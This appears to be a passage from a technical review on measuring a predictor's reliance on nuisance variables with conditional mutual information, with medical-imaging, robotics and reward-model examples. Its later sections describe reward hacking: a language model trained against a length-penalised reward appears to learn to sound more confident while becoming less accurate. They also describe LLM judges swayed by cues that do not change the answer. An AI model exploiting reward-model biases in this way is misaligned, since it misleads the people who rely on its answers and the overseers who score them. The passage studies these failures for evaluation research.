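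They conclude that conditioning on T does not simply subtract its contribution. I(Ŷ; N | T) is the information that output and nuisance share given T, and it can include dependence that appears only when T is known. They accept the measure as a reduction in uncertainty but object to treating it as a transfer of information from one variable to another. They extend this objection to every measure based on conditional mutual information between observed variables.

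James and colleagues are right about credit, but the second series in their example does rely on the coin tosses, because reversing the latest toss would reverse the next value. They suggest that unique information might be a better measure of flow, if researchers could agree on how to measure it. In this example, unique information would be zero, although the coin tosses affect every value. The negatives are a better argument against interpreting conditional mutual information as flow, because there it is 1 bit even though the scanner changes nothing.

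In *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, Ay (2020) proposes a different repair that uses the mechanism producing the output. In his example, the output copies one of two closely correlated inputs and ignores the other, so the conditional mutual information for the copied input is close to zero, as in Janzing and colleagues' example. Ay's measure of information flow groups together input values that the mechanism treats the same way. Both values of the ignored input fall into one group, so the measure assigns zero flow to that input and the full bit to the copied one.

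If the predictor in the severity example received severity and scanner number as separate inputs, this measure would be zero for the scanner, unlike unique information. But computing the measure requires knowing the predictor's output for every combination of inputs. For a network that receives only pixels, someone would first have to separate the scanner's effect on the image from everything else.

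### Six properties and an impossibility theorem

Dutta and colleagues approach the problem from employment law, which can excuse a disparity that arises from a genuine requirement of the job, such as lifting strength for a firefighter. They call the features that represent such requirements critical, and look for a measure of the disparity that the critical features do not excuse. In the notation used here, T contains the critical features and N is the protected attribute. They list six properties that such a measure should have:

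- **Zero influence:** it is zero if the attribute has no causal influence on the output.
- **Visible disparity:** it is positive if the output has unique information about the attribute that T lacks.
- **Masked disparity:** it is positive for a decision such as N XOR U when N is not a critical feature, even though the decision is independent of N. It is zero when a stated condition on the causal model shows that T accounts for all of the influence.
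- **No exemptions:** if no feature is critical, it equals the total disparity, I(Ŷ; N | U), where U stands for all the other causes of the output.
- **More exemptions:** it never rises when another feature becomes critical.
- **Complete exemption:** it is zero if every feature is critical.

They then check three measures that an analyst can compute from data without a causal model. The third also conditions on some non-critical features, X′, that the analyst chooses.

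| Property | Unique information | I(Ŷ; N ∣ T) | I(Ŷ; N ∣ T, X′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero influence | Yes | Not always | Not always |
| Visible disparity | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Masked disparity | No | Only if T determines the mask | Only if T and X′ determine the mask |
| No exemptions | No | No | No |
| More exemptions | Yes | No | No |
| Complete exemption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No column has all six, and their theorem shows that no measure that depends only on the joint distribution of the observed variables can satisfy the whole list. The proof uses two models with the same structure as the negatives and the job ad. In both, the predictor receives N and T and computes T XOR N. In the first model, T is N XOR U, like the brightness of the spot, so the two influences of N cancel and the output is U. In the second, T is U, like coding skill, and the output is N XOR U.

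In both models, N and T are independent fair coin flips and the output is their XOR, so the observed variables have the same distribution. Any measure computed from that distribution gives both models the same value. It therefore cannot satisfy both zero influence, which requires a value of zero for one model, and masked disparity, which requires a positive value for the other.

Changing the scanner alters the brightness of the spot, but changing gender does not alter coding skill. This difference lies outside the predictor, whose code is the same in both models, so reading the code would not reveal it.

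With a complete causal model, a measure can have all six properties. Dutta and colleagues construct one by dividing the hidden causes into two groups, adding one group to the attribute and the other to the output, and computing the unique information. The measure is the smallest value over all such divisions. They acknowledge that it is hard to compute with many hidden causes, even if the model is known.

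They also simulated training with a penalty on a measure that gives a false alarm. In one simulation, a network decided who should see an advertisement for an editor's job. The attribute was whether a person was a native English speaker. Being a native speaker raised a person's writing score, which was the critical feature. The correct labels did not depend on the attribute, and the network learned them almost perfectly without a penalty. A penalty on I(Ŷ; N | T) significantly reduced its accuracy and slightly increased the disparity it was meant to remove. A penalty on unique information had little effect on accuracy.

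In another simulation, the writing score masked the influence of people's politics, and only the penalties based on conditional mutual information reduced that influence. When a non-critical feature was the mask, only conditioning on that feature as well worked. The penalties were all approximations based on correlations, so the results are not a clean comparison of the measures. But they match the table, and they mean that an analyst needs to know something about the causes before choosing a penalty.

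### Are the properties compelling?

For anyone who wants to measure reliance, zero influence is close to a definition. Masked disparity is also hard to reject, because a predictor that reverses its output whenever the nuisance changes is as reliant as it can be. Dutta and colleagues show that no measure computed from data can satisfy masked disparity, even on its own. The same is true of the no-exemptions property, since the total disparity is zero in one of their two models and 1 bit in the other. The theorem therefore holds even if the remaining four properties are rejected.

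The visible disparity property is more doubtful. In the wrong-label example, the scanner has no influence on the output, so the zero influence property requires a value of zero. But the output has 0.211 bits of unique information about the scanner, so the visible disparity property requires a positive value. No measure can satisfy both properties in this example, even with a causal model. They are compatible only under Dutta and colleagues' assumption that the attribute (here, the scanner) is independent of the other causes.

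Visible disparity also depends on how unique information is defined, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition. They report criticisms of Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, including that it can overstate redundancy by creating artificial correlation between the sources. The betting argument has also been disputed, because in a more general kind of game, unique information can depend on more than the two pairwise distributions.

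*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no decomposition can have all three of these desirable properties: parts that are never negative, a chain rule for the target, and values that stay the same when the outcomes are relabeled. Ordinary mutual information has all three. A decomposition with the first and third properties therefore cannot have the chain rule, so its results for the scanner and the hospital need not add up to its result for the two together.

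The two properties about exemptions suit law better than a test for reliance. If every pixel of the X-ray counts as critical, complete exemption gives predictor B a score of zero, because those pixels include the marker. A measure may also be sound even if it rises when T gains a variable. I(Ŷ; N | T) rises from 0 to 1 bit when T gains coding skill, which exposes real reliance, and by the same amount when T gains the brightness of the spot, which creates a false alarm. The rise is a reason to investigate how the new variable is related to the nuisance.

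*Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues, 2021) proposes a score for how much a set of features contributes to discrimination. Khodadadian and colleagues require the score to be zero if the features are independent of the protected attribute, because such features cannot act as a proxy for it. A feature equal to N XOR U would then score zero, whereas Dutta and colleagues require a positive value for a decision equal to N XOR U. The requirement prevents the false alarm for the negatives but not the one for wrong labels. Their score is a product of three information quantities, and all three would be positive if the feature were the perfect predictor's output.

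Dutta and colleagues point out that their six properties mostly determine when the measure is zero and in which direction it may move, so measures with quite different scales could satisfy all six. Accepting the properties therefore doesn't settle how large the measure should be.

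## What does a given number of bits say about errors?

I(Ŷ; N | T) limits how far the output's distribution can shift, on average, when someone who already knows the task variables also learns the nuisance. The size of a shift is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which for a yes-or-no output is the difference between two flag rates. If a predictor flags 90% of all diseased patients but 81% of those from scanner 0, learning that a diseased patient was on scanner 0 shifts the flag rate by 9 percentage points.

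To derive the limit, let D(n, t) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distribution of outputs at nuisance value n and task value t from the distribution at t alone. Rearranging the definition of the measure gives a weighted average of these divergences:

I(Ŷ; N | T) = Σ p(n, t) D(n, t).

By Pinsker's inequality, each shift is at most √(D(n, t) / 2), with D in nats. The average shift is therefore at most the average of these square roots. Because the square root is a concave function, that average is at most the square root of the average:

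average shift ≤ √( I(Ŷ; N | T) / 2 ).

With I in bits, the right-hand side is about 0.59√I. For predictor D, which copies the scanner for 10% of images and has 0.006 bits, the limit is 4.6 points and the actual average shift is 1.8. For B, the limit is 40 points and the actual shift is 18. Small values of I are less reassuring than they look, because halving the limit requires cutting I to a quarter.

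When T is the label, a shift in the flag rate is also a shift in the error rate. The inequality therefore limits how far the error rates on individual scanners can differ from the overall rate for the same label. It does not limit that overall rate, since a predictor that flags nobody has zero bits of dependence on the scanner but misses every diseased patient.

Pinsker's inequality is loose when rates are close to 0% or 100%. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends inverting the divergence numerically for a tighter limit. Suppose a predictor misses 1% of diseased patients and the divergence for one scanner is 0.01 nats. Pinsker's inequality allows a miss rate of up to 8.1% on that scanner, but the exact limit is 2.7%. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, shift ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)), is tighter than Pinsker's for divergences above 1.594 nats, or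 2.3 bits, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018). The measure never gets that high for a yes-or-no output, but the divergence for a single rare group can.

### Averaging over rare groups

A conditional mutual information of about 0.08 bits can arise in two very different situations. Suppose half the patients are diseased and a hospital assigns patients to its two scanners at random. In the first situation, each scanner takes half of the images, and the predictor flags a third of the patients on scanner 0 and two thirds on scanner 1, whether or not they are diseased. In the second, scanner 0 takes only 1% of the images, and the predictor is right about everyone on scanner 1 and wrong about everyone on scanner 0.

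| | Even split | Rare scanner |
|---|---|---|
| I(Ŷ; N ∣ Y) | 0.082 bits | 0.081 bits |
| Limit on the average shift | 16.8 points | 16.7 points |
| Actual average shift | 16.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Largest shift on either scanner | 16.7 points | 99 points |
| Overall error rate | 50% | 1% |
| Error rate on scanner 0 | 50% | 100% |

The limit is almost exact for the even split. It also holds for the rare scanner, but it is unhelpful there because the 99-point shift affects too few patients to change the average much.

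The average shift within a single group is at most √(I / (2s)), where s is the group's share of the cases. This holds because no term in the weighted average is negative, so the group's terms cannot add up to more than I. For the rare scanner the bound is 167 points, which is uninformative because a shift cannot exceed 100 points. To guarantee a shift below 10 points in a 1% group, the conditional mutual information would have to be below 0.0003 bits, and with 2,000 images chance alone produces more than twice that.

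Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) proved in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* that if a representation shares little information with a protected attribute, no decision rule that uses only the representation can have very different selection rates for two groups. They use unconditional mutual information, but the argument also works within each value of T. With more than two groups, their limit on the gap in selection rates is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) relies on this result and notes that it limits an increasing function of the gap, which must be inverted to limit the gap itself.

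A different measure of dependence does not necessarily help. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on the gap between groups' average scores from the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which compares similarities between cases instead of probabilities. The limit contains a factor of up to √2 divided by the smallest group's share, which is about 141 when that share is 1%.

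Researchers who study leaks from computer systems have long objected to averaging. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) argues that an average number of bits suits a channel that is used many times, but not an attacker who sees a single output. A patient who gets one scan is in much the same position. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) studies an alternative called maximal leakage, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output can improve an observer's chance of correctly guessing anything about the secret. It depends on which values of the secret can occur, but not on how common they are.

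In the rare-scanner example, the output's maximal leakage about the scanner within each label is 1 bit, whether that scanner takes 1% of the images or one in a million. The mutual information falls towards zero as the scanner gets rarer, so no fixed multiple of it is an upper bound on maximal leakage. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) leaves open whether mutual information is too low in practice or maximal leakage is too high. Maximal leakage also averages over outputs, and *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) points out that it stays small if the most revealing outputs are rare.

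### Comparing values

The same gap in error rates can correspond to different numbers of bits. For example, a nuisance that splits the patients evenly contributes 0.007 bits if it moves the miss rate from 45% to 55%, but 0.037 bits, about five times as much, if it moves the rate from 1% to 11%. Nuisances also differ in the maximum number of bits they can contribute, and dividing by that maximum corrects for this only partly.

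Values for different nuisances can't be added together either. If each scanner has its own technician, B has 0.469 bits for the scanner, 0.469 for the technician, and still only 0.469 for the two together. More detailed records can also raise the value. A hospital's name determines its region, so the value for hospitals can't be lower than the value for regions. A ranking of nuisances by bits may therefore partly reflect how detailed the records are for each one.

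Gohil, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Cross Mutual Information*, argue against directly comparing mutual information estimated separately under different conditions, because each estimate is conditional on the condition it came from, which can remove redundant information or add synergy. They propose taking the log ratios from a reference dataset and averaging them over the cases in the new one. This cross mutual information measures how strongly the relationship in the reference data appears in the new data, and it can be negative.

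Suppose B moves to a second hospital, where the scanner agrees with the label in only 10% of cases. Its conditional mutual information is 0.469 bits there too. The cross value applies the log ratios from the original archive to the second hospital's patients. Those ratios were 0.152 bits for patients on the usual scanner for their label and 3.32 bits for the rest, and the second hospital reverses the proportions of the two groups. The cross value, averaged within labels, is therefore 0.1 × 0.152 + 0.9 × 3.32 = 3.0 bits. The rise from 0.469 to 3.0 bits shows that the patients' distribution over the scanners has changed, although B has not. The method needs reference data that cover the new cases. In a simulation where the reference data did not cover them, Gohil and colleagues found that their nearest-neighbour estimates varied widely from sample to sample.

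### The value has no sign

Predictor B is right 90% of the time at the first hospital and 10% of the time at the second, but its conditional mutual information is 0.469 bits at both. The measure depends on how strongly the output and the scanner are associated among cases with the same label, not on whether the scanner indicates the right diagnosis. Swapping the two scanner numbers in the records would not change the value.

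Conditional mutual information also doesn't measure the direction of an effect. It can be the same for a reward model that adds a point to long answers as for one that deducts a point, though training a language model on the first would make its answers longer and training on the second would make them shorter.

### What happens when the data change

B's accuracy fell at the second hospital because the scanner's correlation with the label reversed. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) works out exactly when a correlation in the training data leads to errors elsewhere. (Out-of-distribution, or OOD, data differ systematically from the training data.) The label Y, a true signal Z and a shortcut S each take the values −1 and 1. The data come from several sources, which Li calls families, and the shortcut's correlation with the label,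 ρ, varies between them. The shortcut matches the label with probability (1 + ρ)/2, so 90% agreement means ρ = 0.8. The classifier predicts the sign of w_Z Z + w_S S. Li fits the two weights by logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights.

In the first theorem, the true signal is always right. If the average correlation in training, ρ_train, is strictly between 0 and 1, the fitted weights satisfy 0 < w_S < w_Z. The classifier uses the shortcut, but the true signal always outweighs it, so the classifier makes no errors on any source, even one where the shortcut is always wrong. Within each label, however, the score takes one value when S = 1 and another when S = −1. When the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time, I(score; S | Y) is therefore 0.469 bits, as high as B's.

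In the second theorem, the true signal can also be wrong, and its errors are independent of the shortcut's. The true signal's correlation with the label is γ on every source. If ρ_train is greater than γ, the fitted classifier outputs the shortcut for every input. On a new source its error rate is (1 − ρ_test)/2, compared with (1 − γ)/2 for the true signal. It does worse than the true signal only if ρ_test is below γ, and worse than guessing only if ρ_test is negative.

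Li's simulation uses γ = 0.55 and ρ_train = 0.80, with two new sources. The table gives the theoretical error rates and the shortcut rule's dependence on S.

| Data | Shortcut matches label | Error rate, shortcut | Error rate, true signal | I(decision; S ∣ Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, ρ = 0.80 | 90% | 10% | 22.5% | 0.469 bits |
| New source, ρ = 0.70 | 85% | 15% | 22.5% | 0.610 bits |
| New source, ρ = −0.30 | 35% | 65% | 22.5% | 0.934 bits |

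The same classifier does better than the true signal on one new source and worse than guessing on the other. Li repeated the training 1,400 times at each of 15 sample sizes, up to 600 cases, and found the same contrast. On the source with ρ = 0.70, the dependence is higher than in training and the shortcut is still the better rule.

Li's model has two binary inputs and a linear classifier, so its thresholds will not carry over to a deep network. The network's error rate on a new source would still depend on ρ_test, which cannot be measured from the original data.

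### Do out-of-distribution test sets reveal shortcuts?

The usual remedy is to test a model on data from another source and hope that the shortcut fails there. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked whether this works for models that answer questions by picking a passage from a text. They ranked ten models trained on the SQuAD dataset, five of them popular downloads, in two ways.

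One ranking used accuracy on five datasets that earlier researchers had used as out-of-distribution tests. The other used five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each shortcut, Štefánik and colleagues split the SQuAD validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and measured the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. They call this drop reliance, but in the terms used here it is dependence, because they didn't change the questions and the two groups may also differ in difficulty.

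They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

| Test data | τ with the average shortcut ranking |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD validation set (same source as training) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

(Another table in the paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA.) So two of the five out-of-distribution sets were much worse guides than ordinary validation data. The top model on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions lost 4.65% of its accuracy on average when a shortcut didn't apply, compared with 3.61% for the model least affected by shortcuts. Ten models give only 45 pairs, so two or three pairs account for the difference between 0.70 and 0.81. The gap between 0.70 and 0.09 is harder to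 attribute to chance.

One explanation is that the new data contain the same shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on TriviaQA or SearchQA, its accuracy dropped by 15% or 16% without the shortcuts, about five times as much as for a model trained on SQuAD. This resembles Li's source with ρ = 0.70, where the shortcut still works. But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA gave the best ranking. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formats, such as the markers between sections in SearchQA, made some datasets mainly a test of how well a model handles the format.

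### Moving a bias instead of removing it

A developer who finds a high value for one nuisance usually tries to lower it, which can make the model depend more on something else. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In the length-penalty experiment described earlier, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against a separate reward model and subtracted a multiple of the answer's length from the reward. They ran each setting four times.

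| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 62% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Lamparth and colleagues infer that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes words, and that the language model then earned reward by sounding sure. The evidence for this is incomplete. Confidence rose by four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, so some of the harm may have come from losing useful content along with the length. They acknowledge that they did not test directly whether the reward had come to depend more on confidence. They also used only one reward model and one training dataset, and the 95% interval for the 41% runs from 29% to 52%.

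Their theoretical result does not depend on this experiment. They prove that no score computed from a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or removes useful information. Such scores include I(reward; length | T) if T consists of the true reward or other listed features. The proof keeps the answers and rewards the same and shows that changing only the language model that training starts from can produce all three outcomes. To tell them apart, a developer has to measure the true quality and the other unwanted features of the answers the language model gives after training. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported all of this.

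They also re-tested a published correction that subtracts the overall trend of reward with length. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and for three of the five models the correlation changed from positive to negative. The correction looked successful when the prompt was left out of T, but a system that picks the best of 64 answers to a prompt compares only answers to that prompt, so T should include the prompt.

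The chain rule shows why one low value cannot vouch for other nuisances:

I(Ŷ; (N₁, N₂) | T) = I(Ŷ; N₁ | T) + I(Ŷ; N₂ | N₁, T).

The first term on the right can be zero for any value of the second. Suppose B stops using the scanner marker and instead outputs which of two technicians took the image. If the technician also matches the label in 90% of cases, and is unrelated to the scanner within each label, B's conditional mutual information with the scanner falls from 0.469 bits to zero, while that with the technician rises from zero to 0.469 bits. Testing more nuisances helps, but Lamparth and colleagues would still claim only "no substitution within the measured panel."

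### Companion figures

Most of these defects have a remedy that an analyst can compute from the same test set.

| What the number of bits leaves out | Figure to report with it |
|---|---|
| A large effect in a rare group | The divergence D(n, t) and number of cases for each group |
| The direction of the effect | The difference in flag rate or average score between nuisance values, with its sign, for each t |
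| Whether the predictor is right | The error rate for each combination of nuisance and label, and the highest of these |
| Accuracy when the groups' shares change | The same error rates, weighted by the new shares |
| Dependence on other nuisances | A separate value for each, with a list of those tested |

For the rare scanner, the divergence is 6.64 bits on scanner 0 and 0.014 bits on scanner 1, so separate figures reveal the problem that the average hides. The error rates for each group also explain why B's accuracy differs between the two hospitals. At both, B is always right when scanner and label agree and always wrong when they differ. Weighting these rates by the second hospital's group shares gives an accuracy of 10%, which the first hospital could have predicted before sending B there. A's error rate is 10% in all four groups, so its accuracy is 90% for any mix of the groups. The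 calculation assumes that the predictor behaves the same way within each group at the new hospital, which may be false if, say, the disease is milder there.

Worst-group error, the highest rate in the table of groups, is the figure to check for harm, but it can't replace conditional mutual information. The predictor that flags nobody has a worst-group error of 100% and no dependence on the scanner. In Seo and colleagues' models, Group DRO halved the worst-group error but barely changed Cobias. Worst-group error is also unreliable when groups are rare. A 1% group in a test set of 2,000 has 20 images, and a predictor that gets all 20 right could still have a true error rate of almost 14% on that group at the 95% confidence level.

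## How can a test be designed so that the measure reflects the nuisance's effect?

In most archives, scanner and diagnosis are correlated. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol for software that grades prostate biopsies, explains that clinical sites sample their patients in different ways and use different scanners, so some scanners record more severe disease than others. If the validation data contain the same correlation, a model whose predictions depend on the scanner will look more accurate than it is. A tester who can choose each patient's scanner can remove the correlation.

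### Assigning the nuisance at random

Suppose the hospital tosses a fair coin to decide which scanner each new patient goes to. Each scanner then gets half of the patients with each label, and H(N | Y) rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit. B still outputs the scanner number, so it scores the full 1 bit, while A still scores zero. Neither score depends on how closely scanner and label agreed in the training data.

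The table compares I(Ŷ; N | Y) before and after the coin toss for these two and for four predictors from earlier sections.

| Predictor | Archive | Coin toss | Outputs that N would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 0.469 | 1 | 100% |
| Flags severe cases, severity unrecorded | 0.139 | 0 | 0% |
| Always right, 10% of labels wrong | 0.211 | 0 | 0% |
| D, copies the scanner for 10% of images | 0.006 | 0.015 | 10% |
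| N XOR U | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Assigning the scanner by coin flip makes it independent of everything about the patient, recorded or not, so unrecorded severity and wrong labels no longer cause false alarms. Masking can still occur, and a predictor that outputs N XOR U still scores zero.

Random assignment does not protect against a badly chosen T. The scanner was already independent of the patient in the example with the photographic negatives, which still produced a false alarm of 1 bit. T should therefore contain only variables that the nuisance cannot affect. Under that condition I(N; T) is zero, and the chain rule gives

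I(Ŷ; N | T) = I(Ŷ; N) + I(N; T | Ŷ).

The last term is never negative, so conditioning on T cannot lower the value. The same argument applies to each further variable. Here every rise reflects the predictor's real reliance on the nuisance, whereas a rise in archive data might not.

### When the measure equals causal strength

Janzing and colleagues worked out when conditional mutual information measures the strength of a cause. They start from five postulates about the strength of an arrow, or a set of arrows, in a causal graph:

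- **Causal Markov condition:** if a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without them still fits the data, meaning that every independence it implies holds.
- **Mutual information:** if the graph contains only X → Y, the strength of the arrow is I(X; Y).
- **Locality:** the strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes.
- **Quantitative Markov condition:** the strength of X → Y is at least I(X; Y | the other direct causes of Y).
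- **Heredity:** if a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in it.

The fourth postulate sets a minimum because only the arrow can produce that conditional dependence. Janzing and colleagues do not claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy all five.

A vaccine example illustrates the measure that cuts the causal arrow. Older people request the vaccine more often, and it protects them less well. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes.

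For a predictor, let U be everything except the nuisance that determines the output. The strength of N → Ŷ is

Σ p(n, u, ŷ) log₂ [ p(ŷ | n, u) / Σ p(n′) p(ŷ | n′, u) ],

where the sum in the denominator runs over all nuisance values n′. The formula for I(Ŷ; N | U) is identical except that it has p(n′ | u) in place of p(n′). The two are therefore equal when nuisance and content are independent, as in the graph N → Ŷ ← U with no other path between N and U. A coin toss produces exactly this graph.

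The equality requires conditioning on all of U. A randomised test that holds only the label fixed gives a lower bound on the strength, and the bound can be far below it. For D, the bound is 0.015 bits and the strength is 0.1 bits, if D copies the scanner for the same patients on both machines. For N XOR U, the bound is zero and the strength is 1 bit.

U must also exclude anything the nuisance affects. A predictor that corrects the negatives receives both the scanner number and the brightness of the spot. If brightness counts as a separate cause, the direct arrow from scanner to output has a strength of 1 bit, even though changing the scanner doesn't change the output. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar objection with the example of a contraceptive pill. The pill may cause blood clots directly, but it also prevents pregnancy, which causes them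 too. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the pill would have no total effect on clots, but the heredity postulate would still give its arrows a positive joint strength. A tester measuring the total effect should treat the making of the image as part of the predictor and let U describe the patient.

Redundant cues cause the opposite problem. Janzing and colleagues describe a receiver that takes a majority vote among several copies of one bit. Cutting the causal arrow from any one copy to the receiver has no effect because the other copies outvote the corrupted one, but cutting all the arrows destroys the message. Similarly, if a model uses three scanner markers and follows the majority, a test that changes one marker at a time will never change its output.

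### Information flow and channel capacity

Ay and Polani's information flow replaces observed probabilities with probabilities under intervention. Schamberg and colleagues give it as

I(N → Ŷ) = Σ p(n) Σ p(ŷ | do(n)) log₂ [ p(ŷ | do(n)) / Σ p(n′) p(ŷ | do(n′)) ].

Without the "do", information flow would be ordinary mutual information, which is 0.320 bits for A in the archive. A's information flow is zero, because A would flag half of the patients whichever scanner they all used. A randomised trial would measure information flow if it used each scanner as often as the archive does.

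A conditional version also sets other variables by intervention. Janzing and colleagues object that its value depends on the causal relation between those variables and the nuisance, even when the joint distribution stays the same. Suppose two departments each own one scanner, so the department determines the scanner. Setting the department then fixes the scanner, and the conditional flow from scanner to output is zero, even for B. If the scanner determined the department instead, the conditional flow would be 1 bit for the same data.

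*Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2016) recommends measuring potential influence by channel capacity, the highest mutual information possible across all input frequencies. In a hypothetical city where smoking always causes lung cancer but very few people smoke, the factual influence of smoking is small because smoking is rare, while its potential influence is large.

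If a tester uses every nuisance value equally often, the result is a third quantity, which Gao and colleagues call uniform mutual information. Its value depends on how finely the tester divides the nuisance. Suppose a predictor flags every healthy patient on one scanner and none on nine others. For healthy patients, the uniform mutual information is 0.469 bits if the tester counts ten scanners separately, but 1 bit if the tester treats the other nine as a single type. The capacity is 1 bit in both cases.

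The next table shows the measures for B when scanner 0 takes only 1% of the images, and for N XOR U when each scanner takes half.

| Measure | What it answers | B, rare scanner | N XOR U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | How much would the output reveal about a randomly assigned scanner, at the archive's frequencies? | 0.081 bits | 0 |
| Channel capacity | How much could it reveal at any frequencies? | 1 bit | 0 |
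| Causal strength, given U | How far would the data change if each patient's output used a random scanner? | 0.081 bits | 1 bit |
| Paired comparison | How many outputs would change on the other scanner? | 100% | 100% |

Of these four, only the paired comparison is unaffected by both rarity and masking.

### Showing the same content with each nuisance value

In a paired test, the predictor receives the same content once with each value of the nuisance, and the tester counts the outputs that change. If the nuisance has two equally common values and the output is a deterministic yes or no, a changed output identifies the nuisance value for that content and contributes 1 bit to I(Ŷ; N | U), and an unchanged output contributes nothing. The share of changed outputs is therefore the causal strength in bits, so D, whose output changes in 10% of pairs, has a causal strength of 0.1 bits.

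The tester doesn't need to know what U is, because each patient serves as their own comparison. For N XOR U, changing N switches half of the outputs on and half off, so analysts should report the changes in each direction as well as the net difference.

Pairs also make it easier to support a claim that the nuisance has no effect. If no output changes among 200 randomly chosen patients, the share that would change in the population is below 1.5% with 95% confidence, and with 2,000 patients it is below 0.15%. These bounds require no assumption about how the output varies with severity.

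Pathologists can run such tests because a tissue slide can go through several scanners. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 tissue regions from 48 slides, each captured by the same five scanners, with the images aligned so that only the scanner differs. *Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images* tests a model that predicts whether a tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. The test used 323 lung cancer specimens and six scanners, one of them at two magnifications. Even with one scanner excluded, the model's predictions agreed across the other five in 90.4% of cases, so the prediction for roughly one specimen in ten depended on the scanner.

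Some of those differences may come from scores so close to the threshold that any small disturbance could push them across it. Changing only the magnification on one scanner altered 7.1% of the predictions. A second scan on the same machine with the same settings would show how much of the disagreement is ordinary noise.

A test can also compare the scores themselves. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study of identical slides in which the area under the ROC curve stayed largely stable across scanners, but calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) shifted. That shift would matter to a hospital that acts at a fixed probability threshold.

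### Robots, judges and reward models

For robots, a tester can pair an instruction with a visual cue that accompanied a different task in training. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In training, each of two tasks always came with its own camera viewpoint. In the test, the researchers swapped the viewpoints and recorded how often the robot attempted the task that matched the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

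The model π₀ followed the viewpoint in 99% of the swapped episodes and never completed the instructed task. It succeeded in 70% of the episodes with familiar combinations. Those familiar episodes could not have exposed the shortcut, because the viewpoint never varied within a task and the ceiling H(N | T) was therefore zero. The ceiling is also zero for the swapped episodes alone. An analyst has to pool familiar and swapped episodes to get a useful conditional mutual information. Pooling them in equal numbers raises the ceiling to 1 bit. A policy that always follows the viewpoint then scores 1 bit, and one that always follows the instruction scores zero.

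Another model, SmolVLA, never attempted the wrong task but completed the instructed one in only 10% of swapped episodes, so low success alone does not show that a model relies on a shortcut. Gerigk and colleagues also changed the training to make the visual features a less stable guide to the task. This reduced π₀'s shortcut rate to zero and raised its success on swapped episodes to 48%, although a linear readout could still identify the task from the visual features. On a physical robot, with cup colour and background as the cues, a SmolVLA variant went from following the cues every time to following the instruction every time. That result comes from 40 swapped episodes and one training run per condition.

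When a language model grades answers, the tester can add a cue without changing the rest of the text. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) took answers to 4,500 questions and made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each for seven kinds of cue. Four of the cues leave the answer unchanged, such as a prefix that attributes it to GPT-4 or GPT-2. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. Unfavourable cues lowered a judge's average score by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues seemed to matter much less, raising the average by between 0.02 and 0.24 points.

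The small average gain combines effects in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-8B scored answers about 0.78 points higher when they came with a statement that someone had carefully revised them, and about 0.46 points lower when they came with a note that 92% of reviewers had found them helpful. Xu and colleagues define an unbiased judge as one whose expected score stays the same when the framing changes. A judge could meet that definition even if many of its individual scores changed. Xu and colleagues could also use their pairs to count those changes.

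Reward models give the clearest contrast between dependence and effect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses three answers to each school maths problem: a correct one of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a wordier version of the correct one, of about 477. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer higher than the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or wordy. An older model scored the correct answer higher more often when it was wordy, while several newer models did so less often.

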